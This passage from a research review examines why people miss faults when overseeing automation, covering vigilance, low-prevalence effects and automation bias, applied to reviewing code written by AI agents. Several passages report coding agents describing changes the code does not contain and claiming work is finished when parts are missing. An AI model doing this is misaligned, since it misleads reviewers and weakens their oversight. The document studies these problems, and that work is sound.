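Participants in many experiments learn after every answer whether they were right, which rarely happens at work. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the shift in criterion considerably larger, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise* likewise found that feedback contributed to security professionals' failure to detect rare fake IDs.

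When targets become rare, people who get no feedback sometimes become more willing to report them, not less. Levari and colleagues showed volunteers dots ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, the volunteers began calling purplish dots blue. Code reviewers might similarly start objecting to trivial things when real faults become scarce.

But rare targets can be missed more often even without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple. The students who sorted blood cells also received none during the main task, although the experimenters had told them how many cells to expect. Feedback may matter mainly because it teaches people that targets are rare. Code reviewers seldom find out quickly whether an approval was a mistake, but experienced ones already know that most changes are sound. The effect is therefore probably smaller in code review than in experiments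 with constant feedback, but there is no good reason to expect it to disappear.

### The missing test on code

No published experiment appears to have varied how rare faults are in the code people review. The closest evidence is from Rahman and colleagues, who looked for faults that had escaped review in real projects. But they compared files by their position in the pull request, so their results can't isolate the effect of rarity.

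The experiments with planted faults don't resolve the question either. Fregnan and colleagues put two faults in the five files each participant reviewed, which is a high rate. But participants didn't know this and had only one short session to learn it, so they presumably brought their usual expectations from work. Their detection rates might have been higher if they had known how common the faults were.

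A proper test of whether code reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare would take a long time. If 1% of changes were faulty, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 changes to encounter 30 faults. At ten minutes per change, that would take 500 hours. A company could instead copy the mammography study by adding a few known faults to its reviewers' ordinary queue and later giving the same faults to reviewers who expect many. It would need a reliable way to keep the planted faults out of the released software.

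## Why do people over-rely on automated work?

People who check a machine's work often check less of it once it has proved reliable. Monitoring a machine too little because one trusts it is called automation complacency. People may also follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, even when better evidence is easy to find. This is called automation bias.

Suppose a coding agent's last 50 changes to the infusion pump were sound. A complacent reviewer skims the next one. A reviewer with automation bias may read it closely enough to wonder about newborn mode, but then accepts the agent's description, "threshold lowered in all modes", without opening the other file. Complacency and automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer in the first review of the morning, but only when a machine did the work. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, sets in as a session goes on,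 whoever wrote the code. The low-prevalence effect is harder to separate from complacency and automation bias, because faults are rare whenever the machine is reliable.

### The ironies of automation

Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the rest is largely work people do badly. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators who once ran the process by hand now watch an automatic system and take over when it fails.

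Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which overstates what Mackworth found. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick off a checklist without paying attention to the items.

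Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge wrote that operators build up knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. The first automated plants could rely on operators who had learned by running plants manually, but later generations would lack that experience. Today's code reviewers mostly learned by writing code, so a similar loss could follow if their successors mainly approve what agents write.

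Even a well-practiced operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator can't check each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

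Code reviewers are better off in this respect, because a program doesn't change while they read and test it. They lose much of that advantage if agents produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. Bainbridge recommended that when operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

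### Monitoring while doing something else

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

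The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants, the share stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so complacency may come from steady behaviour as well as high reliability. A routine that changes every ten minutes keeps giving people a reason to look at it.

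When monitoring was their only task, people caught the automatic routine's failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Competition for attention probably explains this. Steering needs constant correction, while the routine seems to be handling the malfunctions, so people with several tasks look where they seem to be needed. People who are only monitoring have nothing else to look at. Boredom or fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause of missed failures, since it should have affected people with a single task at least as much.

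Code reviewers usually have programming of their own to do, so the multitask result is closer to their situation. But setting aside time for review might not solve the problem, partly because code is complex to check. According to a literature summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), automation bias also appears when people have a single task, and it increases with the complexity of checking the output.

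### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct comparison of people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

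Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters explained that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

Missing an event because the aid did not report it is an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Following a false instruction from the aid is an error of commission. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23% of the students followed all six.

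| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the unaided group's total after subtracting the other two rows.)

The students with the aid did better overall, because its help on 88 events outweighed its harm on 12. If it had failed on more than about 20% of events and students had relied on it just as much, it would have lowered their total score. It would also have done net harm at a lower failure rate if the events it got wrong were the most dangerous ones.

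The students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, and they relied on it anyway, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. Students who thought it failed more often did make fewer errors. Those who said it relieved them of responsibility made more, but they answered that question afterwards, when anyone who had relied on the aid might have described it that way.

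The omissions may partly be a low-prevalence effect. Without the aid, students had to find all 100 events themselves, so they expected one at any moment. With it, they had to find only the six events it didn't announce. Rarity explains the errors of commission less well, because the false instruction directed students to the relevant gauge or part of the map.

Trained pilots made similar errors in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system gave a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

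Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people over-rely on automated work because they like to save effort, work less hard when they share a task, and tend to treat a computer as an authority. A code reviewer could accept an agent's work for all of these reasons, particularly if the agent seems to have more information about the code base than the reviewer does.

### Do instructions, partners or accountability help?

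In a second experiment, Skitka tested several obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students learned in the usual training that they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Neither a partner, the prompt, nor the order to verify made a significant difference. Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The explanation didn't reduce the number of events they missed, which makes sense because people can check an instruction, but when the aid is silent they have no cue that anything needs checking.

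The result for pairs matters for companies that require two approvals. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second reviewer has other work. Both students could see the same aid, so they weren't independent checks.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central part. It concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. Skitka's students who had the problem explained to them still followed more than two of six false instructions, but this was a third fewer than students with ordinary training. Explaining the problem therefore has some value, though it is a different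 remedy from training that includes planted failures.

Making people accountable for their decisions has had less effect than one might expect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they analyzed the data after the experiment, and it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

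Requiring reviewers to sign off imposes accountability from outside, as the experimenters did, so it may not make them check the code more carefully. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected evidence that had not been there. If reviewers do this too, a reviewer who honestly records having checked the newborn mode may be mistaken.

### Doctors with an AI adviser

Medicine provides some of the best recent evidence on professionals, because researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

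Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience therefore reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but the effect was still large. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone, so these gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones.

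The effect is smaller when aided work is compared with unaided work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases that the AI got wrong. They were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time with the AI's advice. Clinicians who had used AI before lost about as much accuracy as those who hadn't.

The researchers also tried selective prediction, in which the AI gives no advice when its confidence is low. Accuracy on the same cases recovered to 62%, but clinicians more often failed to recognise a condition. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, as Skitka's students seem to have done.

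*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, found a more favourable balance. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. On the overall figures, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases before it lowered accuracy.

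Committing to an answer first may have protected these participants, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Code reviewers seldom have that protection, because they usually see the agent's solution first and few would write their own version before reading it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, or about 7% of all the assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

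The most favourable result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. In the first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI. In only 0.6% of observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and 0.2% of observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

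But the 7% and the 0.6% are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. Like a code reviewer's overall accuracy, such figures can look good even if people catch few of the errors. A doctor may reasonably care most about overall accuracy, but a code reviewer's job is to catch the author's errors, so the fall from 63% to 53% is more informative for code review than the 0.6%.

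### When is less checking a mistake?

It often makes sense to check a reliable machine less. A check is worth making if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the chance of catching it and the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes are faulty, a review costs €100, and the reviewer catches half the faults. If a fault costs €10,000, each review prevents an average of €50 in damage and isn't worth doing. If a fault costs €1 million, each review prevents an average of €5,000 and is worth doing. It is therefore reasonable to call a reviewer complacent for skimming changes to the pump's alarm code, but not for skimming changes to a company's lunch menu.

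Complacency is hard to measure because calling monitoring "too little" implies that there is a right amount. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of the unannounced events, but glancing that often might be the best use of attention for someone who also has to handle a joystick. Misses alone therefore can't show that someone should have looked more often. The 1993 experiment showed that people with a constant routine caught fewer failures than people with a changing one, but it didn't show how many they should have caught.

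The objection is weaker for errors of commission, because students who received a false instruction only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be right. It is also weaker in regulated work, where reviewers don't decide how much to check. A standard that requires a full review of level A code already implies that the possible harm justifies the effort. A reviewer who skims that code because the agent is usually right may be acting reasonably given a long queue, but the company then lacks the review evidence listed in its records.

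Much of the problem may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate regardless of its label. Code reviewers may therefore defer to a respected colleague in much the same way as they do to an AI agent, although an agent can submit far more changes than any colleague.

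People also reject good advice from machines. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. The same reviewer can reject a sound change and approve a faulty one, and telling that reviewer to be more suspicious would prevent only the second mistake.

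### Automation bias in European law

EASA's remark about humans in the loop suggests that regulators know about over-reliance, but laws rarely name it. The EU's AI Act is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, which the article calls automation bias.

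These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act's article on human oversight requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. A provider might therefore treat a warning in the manual as enough. The duty also falls on the provider, although the employer controls the overseers' workload and much of their training. Skitka's second experiment suggests that awareness would reduce errors of commission somewhat and errors of omission hardly at all.

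The law would also be difficult to enforce. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, since people also make mistakes without automation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on a series of decisions for signs of inattention. They also warn that providers might push overseers to reject too many sound outputs, because the law mentions only over-reliance.

EU data protection law requires a closer look at what the human contributed. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's score, even when a person had full power to decide otherwise. That rule protects people from automated decisions about them, so it doesn't apply when a manager approves code because an agent's tests passed.

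Article 14 doesn't apply to that manager either. It covers high-risk AI systems, and the pump's alarm program doesn't become an AI system just because an agent wrote it. If the pump also contained a neural network that counted as high-risk, the article's safeguards against over-reliance would cover the nurses who oversee the network's predictions, but not the engineers who review the code.

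## What happens when people review AI-written code?

Most research on attention and automation used radar screens, X-ray images and flight simulators. Researchers have only recently studied people who review AI-written code. In the largest study to track individuals, reviewers approved more of the code and commented less as they gained experience with it. They may have become careless, or the code may have improved. No published experiment appears to have measured what share of faults professional reviewers catch in whole AI-written changes.

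### More approvals and fewer comments

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation, a decline in scrutiny over weeks or months of similar approvals rather than within a single session. They used public records of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. Of the 2,494 people who reviewed these pull requests, 400 reviewed at least ten, and those 400 wrote 11,429 reviews.

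Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. The change is larger between the first and last tenths, because these include only each person's earliest and latest reviews.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
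| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, more than half of the total, reviewers only left comments, so a 30% approval rate doesn't mean that they rejected the other 70%.

About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% stayed the same. Approval of Copilot's pull requests showed a clear rise of 9.1 percentage points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance, although fewer people had repeatedly reviewed pull requests from those agents.

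The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the earlier halves to 13.5 hours in the later ones. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that people read more slowly.

### Habituation, workload or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Habituation may have led reviewers to look less closely after many good experiences. Reviewers may have approved more code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust.

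The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation for rising approvals, mainly because comments fell at the same time. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). The researchers argue that if trust alone explained the rise, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

The number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as on the reviewer's effort, so a decline in comments doesn't by itself show a decline in effort. Suppose a reviewer reads every change with equal care, writes two comments on each one that needs work, and writes none on the others. If the share needing work falls from 50% to 40%, comments fall from 1.0 to 0.8 per review, which is close to the actual decline, and approvals rise. The correlation would also appear if some reviewers' agents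 improved more than others'.

Two checks rule out simpler explanations. Reviewers weren't just receiving smaller changes, since later pull requests were about as large as earlier ones. They also hadn't become more lenient in general. In January, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's, but by June they approved agents' about 10 percentage points more often. However, this shift could also be explained by agents improving while people didn't.

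If better agents caused the rise in approvals, approvals should depend on the date of the review; if habituation caused it, they should depend on how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already reviewed. In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, experience accounted for the rise and the date for almost none of it.

However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date. Experience can also raise approvals for good reasons. Someone who has used an agent for months learns which tasks it does well and how to instruct it, and often reviews pull requests they asked it to write.

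The study did not measure the quality of the code, so it can't show whether a rise in approvals came from reviewers passing more sound changes or more faulty ones. The agents also date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. Better agents would justify more approvals, but the complacency experiments suggest that reliable automation also gives people a reason to turn their attention to other things.

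### Did the comments become vaguer?

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up that September with *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, which examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. They expected habituated reviewers to write vaguer and more repetitive comments before approvals rose, which would give companies an early warning.

Neither prediction held. Review comments showed no steady decline in the variety of words, the unpredictability of word choice, references to specific code, or the share asking for something. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end of the record. Approval rates tended to change before the frequency of references to specific code did, rather than after.

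So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were of much the same kind. This slightly favors justified trust over habituation, because a reviewer who had stopped reading closely would struggle to keep pointing to specific lines. But a habituated reviewer might approve some changes almost unread and comment normally on the rest. Half the comments had 11 words or fewer, which may be too short for these measures to show much.

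The follow-up did find that individuals' later comments differed in overall meaning from their earlier ones by more than random shuffling would produce, but the differences had no common direction. They may reflect changing work, since comments written in the same week often concern the same feature. A program that used these differences to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while always guessing "late" scored 0.71, so a company couldn't rely on the program to spot careless reviewers.

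Yu and colleagues again found the rise in approvals, but in the same data, so this doesn't count as an independent confirmation.

### Changes that nobody else reviews

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found what seems to be the opposite trend in a different set of open-source projects. The share of agents' pull requests merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for people's pull requests.

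Both trends could be real. Projects may now have someone look at most agent-written changes, while each reviewer approves more readily than before. The two studies also cover mostly different periods, since the first study's records end in July 2025.

In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. An EU bank couldn't treat that developer's review as independent approval, but a medical device maker following IEC 62304 might accept it as verification.

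Public records also contain many unexplained decisions. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, collected 4,762 pull requests by AI agents that projects accepted or rejected without comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, while others may not have read it.

Figures from companies are less encouraging, but most come from vendors. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so a team that had merged 10% of its changes unreviewed would now merge about 13% that way. Osmani, who maintains open-source projects, warns that such vendors have an interest in the results, but he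 thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. At Anthropic, only 16% of pull requests received a substantive review before the company introduced an AI reviewer.

When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the code needed more correction.

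### Does an AI label change how people read?

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a label attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, an invented tool, and showed the prompt the tool had supposedly received.

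People had written all the code before October 2021, including the passages labelled as AI-written. Each passage carried that label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from differences in the code.

Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. They spent about 5 extra seconds (a third longer) on one six-line passage and about 15 extra seconds (60% longer) on a 25-line passage. The label made little difference for very short passages.

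Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many believed they had. Participants' eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long jumps as a sign of skimming.

That conclusion depends on how well the length of a jump measures thoroughness. A reviewer who stops at a line to work out what happens at exactly 300 millimetres of mercury would look longer without making shorter jumps. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. Their experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because they planted faults in the files but didn't assess whether participants found them. They also told participants that nobody would judge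 their performance.

Reviewers in this experiment were, if anything, slightly more attentive when they thought an AI had written the code. This doesn't contradict the open-source findings, because a one-hour session with an unfamiliar tool gave them little time to get used to it. If people do become less careful with AI-written code, it probably happens after long experience rather than when they first see the label.

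Twelve of the 32 also said they applied different criteria to AI-labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI might therefore check that the infusion pump's new threshold follows the naming rules, but not whether its value is correct.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as the requirement the code had to meet, so they could have missed a mistake in the prompt itself.

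### Plausible code and confident summaries

Developers who use coding agents say that reviewing the results is hard. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 of them in August and September:

- 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced.
- 55% found large changes, or changes to several files, difficult to review.
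- 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.
- 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

Yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have said this and also agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Some may review carefully in other ways, such as checking behaviour against the requirements. Others may overestimate how thorough they are, as the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment did.

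Of the developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

Agents also ask for permission to act, for example to run a command or read a file containing passwords. Of the developers who said they reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the pull request, so careful code review wouldn't reveal it.

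Wu and colleagues' sample isn't representative. They recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast.

Plausible code can get past reviewers because they trust the agent's description of it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched and interviewed 14 as they built an application with AI. One survey respondent described merging a change after a skim because the model had confidently explained its approach and listed the edge cases it claimed to handle: "The confident tone did the reviewing for me". Trusting such a list is dangerous because agents sometimes describe changes that the code doesn't contain, as Gong and colleagues found.

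In the observed sessions, not reading the code left some participants unable to find their way around it. After each session, the researchers asked participants to explain, fix or change part of the application they had just built. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. Another participant accepted code despite doubts because discarding it would have wasted the money already spent on generating it.

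In the survey, 99.1% of respondents had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers could probably say the same about code from colleagues. Respondents who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, although conscientious people might be more likely to give both answers.

Many practitioners give similar accounts in public. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to sort 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory by hand from the claims in them. Writers commonly said that reviewers skim when their queues are heavy and that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". These are opinions, some from vendors and some perhaps written by AI, and nobody has tested the theory yet.

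### How many faults do people catch?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 86 Python programmers judged single AI-written assertions rather than whole code changes. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true at a given point. For example, an assertion in the pump's code might be that the alarm threshold is never above 300.

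Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases. They rejected only about 26% of the correct assertions, while someone tossing a coin would have rejected half, so the 49% does not show that they were guessing.

If the incorrect assertions count as faults, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.6 and a criterion, c, of about 0.3. Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones only weakly, and they leaned towards accepting assertions. Explanations in plain language did not help overall, which is worrying because an agent's pull request usually comes with one.

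*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small observational study, followed 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. Two participants caught security problems that the assistant hadn't mentioned. One noticed that any user could change another user's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether there were further concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

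Two in 14 is about 14%, which is within the range Braz and colleagues found when people reviewed human-written code without being asked to look for security faults. The sample is far too small for a close comparison, and these participants were writing software rather than reviewing someone else's. Still, the result gives no reason to think people spot security faults more easily in AI-written code.

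Records from real projects confirm that faults get through review, but they don't show how often. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related submissions by AI agents. Projects merged many that contained weaknesses, and often rejected others for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests.

A proper experiment would plant faults in realistic AI-written changes and count how many of them professionals find. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) already planted small faults, such as a changed operator or number, in AI-written code given to students. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment with expert developers, but that experiment tested the effect of AI-written review comments, which didn't help the developers find more of the severe faults.

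### Is AI-written code more faulty?

The highest estimates come from vendors. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. According to Osmani, CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in the pull requests written with AI. Logic and correctness problems were about 75% more common, security problems were 1.5 to 2 times as common, and readability problems were more than three times as common. The overall ratio therefore includes many issues, such as poor readability, that wouldn't make a program misbehave.

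Faros also reported that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved to heavy use of AI. That figure, if accurate, reflects both the quality of the code and how well it was reviewed. Overloaded reviewers would miss more faults even if agents wrote code as well as people do.

Two academic studies found much smaller differences, or none. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without the label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were apparently busier in general. The difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers call the result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether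 a fix concerned the earlier change.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced each bug fix back to the change that had introduced the bug. It compared agents' and people's pull requests quarter by quarter, and the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter.

Both methods count only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed. Developers may also give agents easier tasks, which would make the agents' code look better by comparison. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether current agents write more or less faulty code than people do.

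The evidence on types of fault is somewhat better. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since extended to June 2026, covers 126 studies. The most commonly reported faults were functional bugs, in which the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes, though this partly reflects what researchers chose to look for. Some of the studies are now mainly of historical interest, such as an early test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of the generated code had vulnerabilities.

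Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bug patterns in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes people make. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got plausible but incorrect output.

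Like the pump's forgotten newborn mode, missing parts and misunderstood requirements are hard to find by reading only the changed lines.

### Evidence from regulated firms

No public study appears to measure how many faults reviewers at regulated firms catch in AI-written code. The nearest evidence is the AUMOVIO pilot. Zinovyeva and colleagues report that the developers used the assistant's checking tool more than any other feature, and ran it on both their existing code and generated code. The developers didn't fully trust the generated code, even though it scored well. These findings are reassuring, but the two-week pilot was too short to reveal habituation, and it didn't measure how many faults people found or missed.

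The other evidence comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of agent action, these respondents reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did. Their answers concern permissions rather than code review, and the survey doesn't establish how many of the 65 worked under rules like those for aircraft or medical devices.

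## Can review be redesigned so that people catch more?

Review can probably be redesigned so that people catch more, but most remedies have little direct evidence behind them. Telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for is the best-supported change to code review and one of the simplest. Adding a second reviewer is likely to help less than simple arithmetic suggests. Planting faults in the code can measure how much reviewers miss, but it is less clear that it helps them catch more.

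The remedies also address different causes of missed faults. Some help reviewers pay attention to the code, some change how much evidence they need before objecting (their criterion), and some change how much they trust the machine.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Tried on AI-written code? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Attention | Yes, but apparently without counting missed faults |
| Breaks and rotation | Attention; rotation may also affect trust | Apparently not |
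| Instructions and checklists | Attention | Apparently not in a controlled trial |
| Explaining the code before approval | Attention and trust | Informally |
| Training with machine failures | Trust | Apparently not |
| Planted faults | Criterion and trust | With students |
| A second reviewer | None of these directly; it adds another chance to catch a fault | Yes, but its effect is unmeasured |
| Reading only the riskiest changes | Attention and criterion | Yes, at Meta |

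### Smaller changes

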